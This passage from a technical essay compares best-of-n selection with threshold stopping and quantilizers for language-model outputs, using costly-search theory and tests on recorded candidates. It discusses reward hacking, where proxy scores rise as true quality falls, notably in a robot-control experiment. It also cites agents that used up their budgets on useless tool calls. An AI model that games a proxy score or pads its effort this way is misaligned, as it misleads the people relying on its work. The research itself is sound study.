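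The proof for imperfect verifiers uses a similar idea. In best-of-n, a candidate wins if it outscores the other n − 1, so the highest score among the others acts as a threshold. This threshold varies between batches, and on average a candidate has a 1/n chance of beating it. Rejection sampling with the same average number of draws uses a fixed threshold, which a candidate also has a 1/n chance of reaching. When the curve is concave, loosening a threshold adds more wrong answers than tightening it by the same amount removes, so a varying threshold admits more wrong answers on average than a fixed one.

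The same effect appears in the scores. If the top tenth of candidates pass the threshold, an accepted answer ranks on average 5% from the top of the generator's range. The winner of best-of-ten ranks on average 9% from the top, because 35% of the time none of the ten candidates is in the top tenth.

Dorner and colleagues tested the comparison on the GSM8K grade-school mathematics questions they had used to check their best-of-n formula. On one question, with answers from Llama-3.2-3B, rejection sampling was consistently more accurate than best-of-n for the same average number of draws. This held for both verifiers they plotted, including one whose ROC curve wasn't entirely concave.

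Even the strictest threshold often accepted an answer after only a few draws. To show longer searches on the same charts, the researchers randomly mixed the strictest threshold with a rule that rejects every answer. The mixture uses more draws but is no more accurate, so the last part of those curves is flat by construction.

They then ran both methods on the full GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets. Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers, and Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-32B scored them from 0 to 10. Each final score was the average of five ratings. If rejection sampling found no acceptable answer within 25 draws, it stopped and the problem counted as wrong.

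On both sets, rejection sampling did better than best-of-n when the average number of draws was small, but best-of-n caught up as the average rose. The verifiers gave the same accuracy with few draws and differed only with more, both on GSM8K as a whole and on the single question described earlier.

The theorem covers one question at a time, so it doesn't fully explain the results on whole test sets. With the same threshold for every question, rejection sampling draws more samples on questions where good scores are rare, while best-of-n draws the same number on every question. Some of rejection sampling's advantage on a test set probably comes from using more of its samples on harder questions.

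The ranking can reverse if the two rules have the same maximum number of draws instead of the same average number. Suppose best-of-n scores all n candidates, while the satisficer stops at the first acceptable one and takes the highest-scoring one if none is acceptable. If the ROC curve is concave, the top-scoring candidate is at least as likely to be correct as the one the satisficer accepted, so best-of-n can't be less accurate.

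Iyengar's data on coding agents fit this. On SWE-bench Verified, submitting the top-scoring patch resolved more issues than submitting the first patch to reach a fixed pass mark, even with the best of three marks. The gap was 1.8 percentage points with one attempt and 4.4 with sixteen. With one attempt there is only one patch to choose, so the whole gap comes from counting a search as a failure when it accepted nothing.

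Biologists have compared the same two rules as ways for animals to choose mates. *Mate choice strategies in a spatially-explicit model environment* reports that best-of-n did better in an influential model by Janetos, which ignored what animals lose by searching. A minimum threshold did better in a later model by Real, which included that loss.

At an equal cap, best-of-n has an advantage over satisficing only if the top scores are trustworthy. In the earlier example, where the verifier ranked a few flawed answers above all others, best-of-500 was right 7% of the time. A satisficer that accepted both the flawed answers and the mostly correct band below them would be right about 76% of the time. Raising its cap would not lower its accuracy, because it would usually stop at an answer from that band before drawing a flawed one.

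Rejection sampling also has practical drawbacks. Dorner and colleagues point out that users control its compute use only indirectly, through the threshold, and that it is hard to run in parallel. Modern hardware can generate a batch of answers at once, so rejection sampling may take longer than best-of-n even when it uses fewer draws.

Rho and Lee's system compromises by drawing small batches in sequence and stopping after the first batch that contains an acceptable answer. Its reward model was trained on annotators' rejections as well as their comparisons, so a score above zero means that an answer is more likely to be chosen than rejected, which makes zero a natural threshold. When they tuned the system for speed, it was over 22% faster on average than ordinary best-of-n in their sentiment-writing experiment.

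### Raising the threshold and raising the cap

Two charts of threshold stopping can both show the number of draws on the horizontal axis but describe different experiments. Dorner and colleagues increased the average number of draws by raising the threshold. Someone testing a deployed system with a larger budget would usually raise the cap on draws and leave the threshold unchanged. Wall treats the threshold and the amount of search separately in modelling Simon's theory. A searcher who has trouble finding a satisfactory option can lower the aspiration level or look at more options, and Simon thought that more persistent searchers would rely more on looking at more options.

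The next table shows how much the choice matters. It assumes that the generator is right one time in ten. Scores are normally distributed around 0 for wrong answers and around 2 for right answers, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A search that finds nothing acceptable counts as a failure.

| Threshold | Average draws without a cap | Success, cap of 25 | Success, cap of 200 | Success without a cap |
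|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 14 | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| 3 | 59 | 33% | 90% | 93% |

With the threshold at 1, an eightfold increase in the cap does not improve the success rate. Raising the threshold to 3 at the higher cap lifts it from 37% to 90%. The system had been accepting answers too early, even though the verifier's scores could separate good answers from bad ones. Without the higher-threshold result, the lack of improvement could be mistaken for a limit of the generator or the verifier.

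At a cap of 25 draws, raising the threshold from 2 to 3 cuts success from 60% to 33%, because about two thirds of the searches then run out of draws. The accepted answers are more often right at the higher threshold, but on a chart of success against the threshold, the drop would resemble overoptimization.

If a search that finds nothing counts as a failure, raising the cap at a fixed threshold can never reduce success, as with the pass/fail verifiers described earlier. A pass/fail verifier has no threshold to raise, so a developer can vary only the cap without changing the verifier.

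### Differences in scores, draws and order

When scores are finely graded, the average score of a best-of-n winner keeps rising with n until it nears the highest score the generator can reach. If selection stops at the first candidate above a threshold, the average score levels off, and accepted scores can lie anywhere above the threshold, often only just above it.

Best-of-n selection and stopping at the first good-enough candidate both return the highest-scoring candidate drawn. A satisficer stops at the first candidate to reach its threshold, so all the earlier ones scored lower. A system that always kept its top-scoring candidate may therefore not have been maximising over its whole budget.

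The length of the list and the position of the winner are more informative. Best-of-n always draws n candidates, and if they are independent, its winner is equally likely to be anywhere among them. The satisficer's winner is always the last candidate drawn, unless the search ended in the fallback. The satisficer's number of draws also varies by question. With a cap of 50, it draws two candidates on average when s = 0.5 and about 39 when s = 0.01, while best-of-50 draws 50 in both cases.

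The satisficer's answer also depends on the order of the candidates. Reversing a fixed list would change its answer whenever at least two candidates reached the threshold, which happens over 99% of the time in the pass/fail example with 50 candidates. Best-of-n would return the same answer either way, apart from ties. Reversing the list doesn't change how often the satisficer's answer is right, because the candidates are drawn independently from one generator.

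If a candidate's position in the order helps predict whether it is correct, the success rates can differ too. Suppose a system draws 25 candidates from a weak model and 25 from a strong one. Each candidate passes the verifier with probability 0.135, and 40% of the weak model's passing answers are correct, compared with 90% of the strong model's. Best-of-50 with random tie-breaking is correct about 65% of the time, whichever model goes first. A satisficer is correct about 41% of the time if the weak model goes first and 89% if the strong one does. The same could happen with a single generator that revises its earlier attempts, since its later answers may be better.

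## Stopping early because search is costly or the scores are unreliable

A system that stops at the first candidate above a threshold may be maximising rather than satisficing. If every candidate costs money, a system can maximise score minus cost by stopping at a threshold. If the highest scores are misleading, it can return better answers by selecting less strongly for score.

### When another draw costs more than it gains

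The standard model of costly search comes from economics. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979), Pandora faces closed boxes, each holding a reward drawn from a known distribution. She pays a fee to open each box and can stop at any time, keeping the best reward she has found. For a language model, opening a box means generating and scoring one more candidate.

If all the boxes are alike and each costs c to open, the best rule is to stop once the best reward in hand reaches z, where

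E[max(X − z, 0)] = c.

The left side is the expected gain from one more draw X when the best reward so far is z. Looking one draw ahead is enough because the best reward never falls, so once another draw isn't worth its cost, no later draw will be either.

Suppose that scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and each draw deducts 0.005 from the final result. With a score of z in hand, the expected gain from another draw is (1 − z)²/2, which equals 0.005 at z = 0.9, so the best rule is to stop at the first score of at least 0.9. One draw in ten reaches that threshold, so the search takes ten draws on average. Accepted scores average 0.95 and the draws deduct an average of 0.05, leaving 0.90. This net score equals the threshold, as with the best acceptance price for Simon's house seller. The best fixed-size search, best-of-13, leaves 0.864 on average.

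For this generator, z = 1 − √(2c), so the threshold moves with the price.

| Cost per draw | Threshold | Average draws | Average accepted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 0.00125 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 |

The threshold z also depends on the generator. Weitzman shows that it rises if high rewards become more common or more spread out, but that rearranging the rewards below z has no effect. If every answer that now scores below 0.5 scored 0 instead, Pandora would still stop at 0.9.

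When the boxes differ, each has its own z. Pandora opens them in descending order of z and stops when her best reward exceeds the z of every closed box. A risky box can come first even if its average reward is lower, because it offers a better chance of ending the search. *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading* (2026) applies this approach to choosing which of several language models to query next and when to stop.

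If a pass/fail verifier passes each draw with probability p and a pass is worth R, the formula gives z = R − c/p, so another draw is worthwhile only if pR exceeds c. A searcher that doesn't know p should lower its estimate of p after each failure, and may do best to stop before finding a pass.

Giving up on a question can be optimal even with no penalty per attempt, if many questions share a limited number of attempts. Bae notes that attempt k + 1 at a question solves it for the first time with probability p(1 − p)ᵏ. The 17th attempt at a question with a 5% solve rate is therefore 22 times as likely to add a solved question as the first attempt at one with a 0.1% solve rate. On MATH problems with the small model Pythia-1.4B and an average of 16 attempts per problem, the best division of attempts solved 8.4 percentage points more problems than an equal division. Three rules that gave harder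 problems more attempts either matched the equal division or did worse. Someone who saw only the abandoned problems might think the system was satisficing, when it was maximising the number of problems solved.

### Adaptive stopping in practice

Weitzman's rule needs the distribution of scores, which a developer rarely knows for a new prompt. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) estimates the distribution during the search. After a minimum number of draws, its algorithm fits a curve to the scores above the median and computes a deliberately high estimate of z. It stops when the best score so far exceeds that estimate. The high estimate protects against stopping too soon on a few unrepresentative scores.

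Reward-model scores aren't comparable across prompts, so the algorithm first converts each score to an acceptance rate. Any answer at or above the estimated 99th percentile for its prompt gets a rate of 1, which builds some satisficing into the payoff. If draws were free, Weitzman's searcher would continue forever in the uniform example, but this algorithm would stop at the first answer in roughly the top 1%.

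Kalayci and colleagues tested the algorithm on 200 prompts with four generators and two reward models. They drew 960 answers for each combination and replayed them in 100 random orders. At costs between 0.0002 and 0.002 of the value of an accepted answer, the algorithm's payoff after costs was close to or above that of the best fixed n, even though it did not have the best n as an input. When they gave best-of-n the same average number of draws, the algorithm won more than 54% of comparisons at most costs, counting ties as half a win.

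The best-known result is that adaptive stopping matched best-of-n with 15 to 35% fewer generations. This came from a variant that ignores cost and stops at a fixed target acceptance rate, which the researchers recommend when "good enough" is well defined. The saving therefore comes from a satisficing rule, although its threshold adjusts to each prompt. The saving was largest for the strictest targets. For comparison, a rule given the distribution in the uniform example would save 47% of the 19 draws that best-of-n needs to average 0.95.

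All of these comparisons use reward-model scores. They show that early stopping can reach the same score for less money, but not whether the answers are equally good.

### Cost-based thresholds and aspiration levels

We can't tell from a single threshold why a system uses it, because any threshold z is optimal if the search cost per draw equals the expected gain over z from one more draw. In the uniform example, a system that stops at 0.9 could be stopping optimally given a search cost of 0.005 per draw, or it could have an aspiration level of 0.9 that doesn't depend on search cost.

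Changing the price is more informative. If it quadruples to 0.02, the cost-based threshold falls to 0.8, while a fixed aspiration level stays at 0.9. But Simon's aspiration levels tend to fall when the search is hard, so a searcher that counts expense as part of the difficulty would lower its own too.

The timing and size of the change can still help distinguish a cost-based threshold from an aspiration level. A cost-based searcher has the new price before its first draw, so its threshold should move on the next search by the amount Weitzman's formula gives. An aspiration level that responds only to the number of draws a search takes would not move, because the price doesn't change how common good answers are. One that responds to money spent would probably drift over several searches. But a developer can also set an aspiration level by formula, and if the formula is Weitzman's, the two rules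 are the same.

Changing the generator distinguishes satisficing from optimal search less well. In *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, Adam (1999) studies a searcher who learns about the distributions while searching, and finds that threshold rules remain optimal for a large class of learning rules. An optimal threshold can therefore fall after a run of poor draws, just as an aspiration level would. It can also fall without any learning, once the searcher has used up the best boxes and moved on to worse ones.

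### Choosing how hard to select

Even with unlimited compute, a developer may limit the search because the highest scores are misleading. To compare ways of limiting it, suppose an answer at score percentile u, from 0 to 1, has true quality u − u¹⁰⁰. Quality rises with the score up to about the 95th percentile, where it reaches 0.945, and then falls to zero at the top.

The average quality of the best-of-n winner is then n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100). It is 0.49 with one candidate, peaks at 0.82 with ten, and falls back to 0.49 with a hundred. A developer who knew this would stop at ten candidates, even with the budget for more.

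HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, looks for that peak. It takes a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true-quality grades, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and finds the n at which

∫₀¹ q(u)(1 + n ln u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

where q(u) is the average true quality at percentile u. The winner's percentile has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the rest of the integrand is the derivative of that density with respect to n. The integral is therefore the slope of the quality curve, and a single graded sample is enough to find where the slope is zero. In the example, the answer is n = 10.

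The grades can come from a stronger reward model or an AI judge that is too expensive to run on every answer. Enough of the graded answers need to have scores near the top of the range, where overoptimization occurs. HedgeTune also relies on the theorem that the quality curve turns at most once. This doesn't hold for some reward models, so HedgeTune could find a dip or a minor peak instead of the best point. Plotting the estimated curve would be a sensible check.

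Another approach keeps all the candidates but doesn't always take the top one. *Soft best-of-n* picks candidate i with probability proportional to exp(rᵢ/λ), where rᵢ is its score and λ is a temperature. With λ = 0.1, a candidate scoring 1.0 is 2.7 times as likely to win as one scoring 0.9. A temperature near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very high one gives a random pick. (Khalaf and colleagues use λ for the inverse of the temperature.)

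*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, at a fixed temperature λ, the output distribution of soft best-of-n approaches a limit as n grows. In that limit, each answer's usual probability is multiplied by exp(r/λ), where r is its score, and rescaled. The KL divergence between the output distribution and this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the scores are uniformly distributed and λ = 0.1, the divergence is at most 0.04 nats at 100 candidates, so adding more hardly changes the output. In the example, true quality levels off at about 0.81.

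Khalaf and colleagues tested these methods on 60,000 answers to one prompt. They made the proxy score equal true quality except in the top 5% of answers, where higher scores meant lower quality. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n at the best temperature gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n. This shows only how much tuning can gain when the flaw is artificial, known, and confined to the highest scores.

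They also trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, and used them to select among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Tuning n or the temperature kept true quality at its peak in cases where it would otherwise have risen and then fallen. When the proxy score conflicted with true quality throughout, the best setting was no selection. Such a system would produce a flat curve even though its developer had chosen the setting to maximise quality.

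The same researchers propose *best-of-Poisson*, which draws one candidate plus a Poisson-distributed number of others and keeps the one with the highest score. For uniformly distributed scores, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum needed to reach the same average score. The number of candidates varies, as it does for a satisficer, but it doesn't depend on their scores.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

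Reward models tend to be least reliable on answers unlike those they were trained on. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) adjust the scores for this before selection. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the generator's typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. Their method, caution, subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's score and keeps the answer with the highest adjusted score. Training the network requires prompts and sampled answers but no quality labels.

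The researchers sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with the OASST reward model. They trained the error network only on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), so the other two benchmarks test whether the penalty works beyond its training data. BigBench-Hard is a set of varied reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

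| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty cut the decline from 7.7 points to 1.5 and raised the peak. On the two harder benchmarks, accuracy was highest without the reward model. Yu and colleagues conclude that a less reliable reward model needs a larger penalty.

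It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from better reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. But the answer also lacked the required format, and the penalty favours answers that look like the generator's usual ones, so some of the improvement may come from selecting properly formatted answers.

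Caution still maximises, because it always picks the answer with the highest adjusted score. Huang and colleagues' method instead limits how far the distribution of selected answers can move from the generator's own distribution. Yu and colleagues note that this method seldom beats ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

### Quantilizers and partial satisficing

A *quantilizer* ranks the actions in some ordinary distribution, such as those a human might take, and by design chooses at random from a top fraction of them rather than simply taking the top-scoring one. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. MIRI calls this a formalization of satisficing.

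A 0.1-quantilizer applied to a generator's answers picks at random from the top tenth by score, which is Sriraman and Block's rule with M = 10. This is best-of-ten when there are ten candidates, and a random pick from the top hundred when there are a thousand. As n grows, the average percentile of its choice rises from 0.91 and levels off at 0.95 by design. With a large pool, the rule is equivalent to accepting the first candidate above the 90th percentile.

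Quantilizers choose at random because this limits the expected hidden harm. A 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times as likely as the generator to give any particular answer, so if hidden harm is never negative, its expected hidden harm is at most ten times the generator's. Best-of-ten has the same guarantee, but its winner ranks lower on average. Taylor proves that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with a given limit of this kind.

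The guarantee depends on how often the generator produces disastrous answers. A 0.1-quantilizer can make an answer up to ten times as likely, so if one ordinary answer in twenty is disastrous, it could return a disastrous answer half the time. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. When one choice builds on another, these factors multiply, so two such choices in a row could make a harmful sequence a hundred times as likely.

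A system can also maximise one aim and satisfice on others. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, which chooses an answer token by token to maximise a main reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping the expected value of others, such as harmlessness, above set thresholds. It also limits how far the output moves from the original model's. The method uses thresholds because further increases in the harmlessness score soon stop mattering. On a scale from −36 to 0, GPT-4 judged over 90% of answers scoring −12 or more to be harmless.

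The main measure was the win-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 judged an answer at least as good as a baseline model's. On a safety dataset, SITAlign met its harmlessness target, and its win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of a method maximising a weighted mix of both rewards, though the latter scored higher on harmlessness. Raising SITAlign's threshold made answers less helpful and improved harmlessness only slightly before the improvement levelled off.

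SITAlign should show a plateau in harmlessness but not in helpfulness, so whether it looks like a satisficer depends on which score someone plots. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether this kind of satisficing reduces overoptimization. It might for the rewards with thresholds, because the system gains nothing by raising them past the threshold. It protects the main reward less, because the system can still exploit that reward's errors.

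### When the selector improves

Improving the selector makes some of these rules distinguishable. Suppose developers repair the scores in the earlier example so that quality equals u even at the highest values of u. The table gives average true quality with 100 and 1,000 candidates available.

| Rule | Flawed scores | Repaired scores |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.49, 0.09 | 0.99, 0.999 |
| HedgeTune, not recalibrated (n = 10) | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.91, 0.91 |
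| HedgeTune, recalibrated | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.99, 0.999 |
| Soft best-of-n, temperature 0.1 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.90, 0.90 |
| Random pick from the top tenth, or first above the 90th percentile | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.95, 0.95 |

Every rule returns better answers after the repair, so a gain from a better selector doesn't show that the system was maximising the score. The rules differ in whether extra candidates help afterwards. Recalibrated HedgeTune uses the whole budget again, because only the flaw had kept it from doing so. The quantilizer and the satisficer reach a higher plateau but still gain almost nothing from a larger budget. HedgeTune shows the same pattern if it isn't recalibrated.

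Caution isn't in the table because its result depends on how accurately the penalty targets bad answers. With a perfect penalty, quality would rise towards 0.945 even with the flawed scores. Once the scores are repaired, the best penalty is zero, which gives ordinary best-of-n. A penalty left at its old strength would reject good answers for being unusual.

A cost-based searcher that knows how noisy its scores are should search for longer when the scores are less noisy. Suppose that quality is normally distributed and each draw costs 0.01 standard deviations of quality. If half the variance in the scores is noise, the best threshold takes 28 draws on average to reach. Without the noise it takes 38, because a high score then indicates higher quality and is worth more effort to find.

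However, longer searches alone don't identify such a searcher. A searcher with an aspiration level fixed at a score 2 standard deviations of quality above the mean needs 13 draws on average with the noisy scores and 44 with the clean ones, because noise pushes many mediocre answers above that level.

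## Tests that use recorded candidates and scores

With full records, a developer can measure where a system loses quality instead of inferring it from the shape of a curve. The records must include a pool of n candidates per question, a proxy score for each candidate, and true-quality grades for at least some of the pools. A system that stops early leaves a shorter list, so the developer has to draw and score the missing candidates afterwards. Otherwise the accepted candidate always has the highest score on the list, and threshold stopping looks like best-of-n.

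### Splitting the shortfall

In each completed pool, let B be the true quality of the best candidate, T the true quality of the candidate with the top proxy score, and C the true quality of the one the system returned. Then

B − C = (B − T) + (T − C).

B − T is the *selector loss*, the quality lost because the top-scoring candidate isn't the best one. T − C is the *choice gap*, the effect of returning a candidate other than the top-scoring one. The generator affects B itself, which stops growing with n if the generator can't produce a better candidate.

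Suppose a system may draw up to six candidates and accepts the first that scores at least 80.

| Draw | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 48 |
| 2 | 64 | 70 |
| 3 | 81 | 72 |
| 4 | 77 | 90 |
| 5 | 93 | 80 |
| 6 | 60 | 55 |

The system returns draw 3, so C is 72. Draw 4 is the best candidate, so B is 90, and draw 5 has the top score, so T is 80. The shortfall of 18 points is a selector loss of 10 plus a choice gap of 8. The best quality among the first three draws is 72, so the generator was still producing better answers when the system stopped.

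The choice gap can also be negative. If draw 5 had a flaw that the selector missed, and its true quality were 60, the selector loss would be 30 and the choice gap −12. The total would still be 18, but making this system search the whole pool would lower the quality of its answer, because stopping early had kept it from choosing the flawed one.

The gaps in any single pool depend mostly on luck, so the developer should average each gap over many pools. When answers are either right or wrong, the average of B is coverage, and the average selector loss is coverage minus best-of-n accuracy. With a pass/fail verifier, several candidates tie for the top score, and T is their average quality. The choice gap then averages zero even if the system stops at the first candidate that passes, so the developer can detect the stopping only from the number of draws.

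Errors in the true-quality grades make the selector loss look too large, because the candidate with the highest grade is often one that the grader overrated. A developer can grade each pool twice, using one set of grades to find the best candidate and the other to measure its quality. The loss will then look slightly too small, because the candidate with the highest grade in the first set is sometimes not the best one.

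*Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) also uses fixed pools, but it splits the gain from selection more finely, separating how accurate a verifier is from how often it gives any signal and how much harm it does. A single figure for selector loss would not distinguish an accurate verifier that rarely gives a signal from one that gives signals regularly but is often wrong.

### What each cause predicts

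The table assumes finely graded scores and only one cause at a time. In the first two columns the system uses best-of-n.

| Test | Generator limit | Selector error | Threshold stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the choice the top score in the completed pool? | Yes | Yes | Only sometimes at large n |
| Proxy score of the choice as n grows | Flattens if scores are accurate | Usually keeps rising | Levels off above the threshold |
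| Draws used | All n | All n | Often fewer, varying by question |
| Better selector, same candidates | No gain | Gain | No gain unless the stopping rule changes |
| Better generator, selector error measured again | Best candidate and choice both improve | Choice improves less than the best candidate | Mostly a shorter search |
| Shuffled order | Same choice | Same choice | Choice often changes |
| Clearly better candidate planted | Chosen wherever it is | Missed wherever it is, if the selector misjudges it | Chosen if early, missed if late |

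**Top score.** If a tenth of candidates reach the threshold and the budget is 50, a threshold stopper returns the top-scoring candidate in the completed pool only about a quarter of the time. But soft best-of-n and quantilizers can also return a lower-scoring candidate, without stopping early. A penalty missing from the log could have the same effect. The test should use the scores from the original selection, since a noisy judge may rank a different candidate first when asked again.

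Adding candidates to an existing pool never lowers its top proxy score. Under best-of-n, the average score of the selected candidates can level off if scores have a maximum or the generator keeps repeating itself. In tasks with several steps, that average can fall, because earlier choices change the situations the system faces later.

**Draws used.** A low number of draws suggests that the system stopped early, but not why. It may have reached an aspiration level, or another draw may not have been worth the resources. Using every draw doesn't show that the system compared the candidates. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave language-model agents a search tool that kept failing. When the researchers doubled the budget from 8 actions to 16, agents that knew the budget answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made about twice as many useless calls and succeeded no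 more often.

Counting candidates can also miss early stopping in systems that generate them in parallel. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes 64 solutions at once and scores their intermediate answers. It stops writing all of them as soon as one answer's score reaches a threshold. The number of candidates is always 64, so the saving can be measured only in tokens or time.

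The position of the chosen candidate is also informative, because a searcher with a fixed threshold should return the last candidate drawn unless they run out of candidates. De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest (2009), in *Testing Models of Consumer Search using Data on Web Browsing*, applied this test to people buying books online. Based only on visits made on the day of purchase, 10% of purchases involved two or more stores. In 38% of those, the buyer went back to a store visited earlier, and in 42% of these returns the buyer had not yet tried every store they knew. About one in six multi-store purchases were therefore inconsistent with a fixed threshold.

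Returning to an earlier option rules out a fixed threshold, but not every kind of sequential search. A shopper who learns that prices are higher than expected may go back to an offer that seemed too expensive at first. Similarly, a system that re-estimates its threshold as it searches may return a candidate it had passed over.

Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, explains a further test, which is whether the best option found so far predicts when the search stops. It should if the searcher is satisficing, but not if the searcher fixed the number of options in advance. In the published version of the bookstore study, De los Santos, Hortacsu and Wildenbeest (2012) found that search decisions didn't depend on the prices seen, and concluded that a fixed sample size described the shoppers better. Dean cautions that these data have little statistical power.

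When a new selector chooses from the same pool of solutions, the generator's output is unchanged, so any gain must come from the selector. Kim and colleagues trained a verifier that reads all 64 solutions together before scoring each one. On AMC12, a set of competition mathematics problems, best-of-64 with this verifier was right 58.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the best verifier that scores solutions separately. Apart from sampling error, at least 3.5 points of the older verifier's shortfall were therefore selector loss. The loss could be much larger, because the new verifier also makes mistakes.

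If a better selector brings no gain, that is weaker evidence, because the selector may not have improved enough. For a question that the generator solves one time in ten and a verifier that passes every right answer, the table shows how the precision ceiling rises as the verifier rejects more wrong answers.

| Wrong answers rejected | Precision ceiling |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 25% | 13% |
| 50% | 18% |
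| 75% | 31% |
| 100% | 100% |

A verifier that rejects half of all wrong answers raises the ceiling by only eight points over one that rejects none. Most of the gain comes as the verifier gets close to rejecting every wrong answer, so a developer could improve a verifier considerably and still see almost the same plateau.

*Test-Time Self-Play* varied verifier strength in this way on competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench that the model Qwen3-8B solved sometimes, but less than 70% of the time. Four artificial verifiers rejected 0, 25, 50 or 75% of wrong programs, and three others used the benchmark's public tests, its private tests or both. Drawing more programs and filtering them helped mainly when the verifier was strong enough to reject wrong ones. The sweep measured precision, meaning the share of accepted programs that were right, rather than the chance of returning a right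 answer.

The same experiment also trained the generator on practice problems it had written for each target problem. With the verifier that accepted everything, this training raised accuracy by 35 percentage points, a gain that could only have come from the generator. The training made almost no difference on problems that the original model solved at most 10% of the time.

Developers who change the generator need to measure the selector's errors again, because a stronger generator's mistakes can be harder to catch. In the formal-geometry experiment described earlier, the estimated selector loss was about 2.2 points higher with the larger generator, so someone who tracked only accuracy might have concluded that the larger generator was barely better than the smaller one.

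Planting one excellent answer in the candidate list, early in one run and late in another, can show which of three causes led a system to choose a mediocre answer. If the system stops at the first answer that passes a threshold, it will pick the planted answer when it comes early and miss it when it comes late. If the selector misjudges the planted answer, the system will miss it in both positions. If the system picks it in both positions, the selector can recognise at least this answer, and the original pool probably contained nothing as good. The planted answer should resemble the generator's own work, because a selector may misjudge an answer simply for being unusual.

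An order effect can also come from the way a selector reads the candidates. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), language-model agents chose between products with matched prices or ratings. Order affected the choices of 13 of the 17 models, usually in favour of the product they viewed second. Threshold stopping would favour earlier options, so the direction of the effect helps distinguish the two causes.

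Comparing two ways of presenting the candidates also helps. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) placed a document supporting a wrong answer first in a list of search results. Nearly all the models adopted the wrong answer more often when they had to search and open documents themselves. When they received all the documents in full at the start, order effects were largely undetectable. An order effect that disappears this way probably comes from the search, not from how the model judges what it has read.

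### A robot experiment with planted errors

Selector error is easiest to study when the experimenters introduce it themselves. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, tested one robot-control model, π0.5, which turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. They ran it in simulation on 60 cases from a benchmark that requires the robot to complete a task without breaking safety constraints, such as keeping clear of a person's hands.

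At each decision, the model proposed n short sequences of movements, with n between 1 and 75. A verifier simulated each sequence for five control steps and scored it half on safety and half on progress. The robot carried out the one with the top score, then the process repeated. The perfect verifier used the same simulator as the robot's environment. The other three had planted errors:

- random noise in the predicted positions of objects, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres;
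- a simulated arm that responded too weakly to commands;
- a simulated arm that responded too strongly.

The errors affected only the scores, because the researchers restored the correct simulation before the robot moved. They also rescored every selected movement with the perfect verifier, so each had both a proxy score and a corrected score.

In one task, the robot had to put a frying pan in place. With position noise, going from 5 candidates to 75 raised the average proxy score from 0.119 to 0.196, while the corrected score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task. With the perfect verifier, its success rate reached 100%, so the model could produce the right movements and the planted noise caused the failures. Quality never rose before the proxy score became misleading, so this task doesn't show a rise and fall.

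With the perfect verifier, safe completion across all 60 cases rose from 43.8% with one candidate to about 50% with five, and more candidates added almost nothing. Planted errors can't explain this plateau, since this verifier had none. The control model may have limited safe completion, but the verifier evaluated only five steps ahead, so it could also have missed movements that would help later.

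Khattar and colleagues also distinguished two reasons why the robot might choose an unsafe movement. The verifier may predict the violation but score the movement's progress highly enough to outweigh it, which can happen even with perfect predictions. Or it may fail to predict the violation. To isolate the failed predictions, the researchers re-selected from the first n candidates in saved pools of 75, allowing only movements that the verifier predicted to be safe. With position noise, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. A stricter rule couldn't remove them because it relied on the same wrong predictions.

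Choosing less greedily may have helped. At n = 75, the best setting of soft best-of-n raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm was too weak, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it was too strong. These are negative choice gaps of over four points, and the 53.0% is even higher than the perfect verifier's 49.8%. But each result came from 600 episodes, and differences of this size could be chance, especially since these were the best of four settings.

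### Reading curves task by task

With planted errors, average safe completion across the 60 robot cases rose slightly as n grew. This average hid some large falls.

| Cases | Planted error | Candidates | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | None | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% |
| All 60 | All three, averaged | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% |
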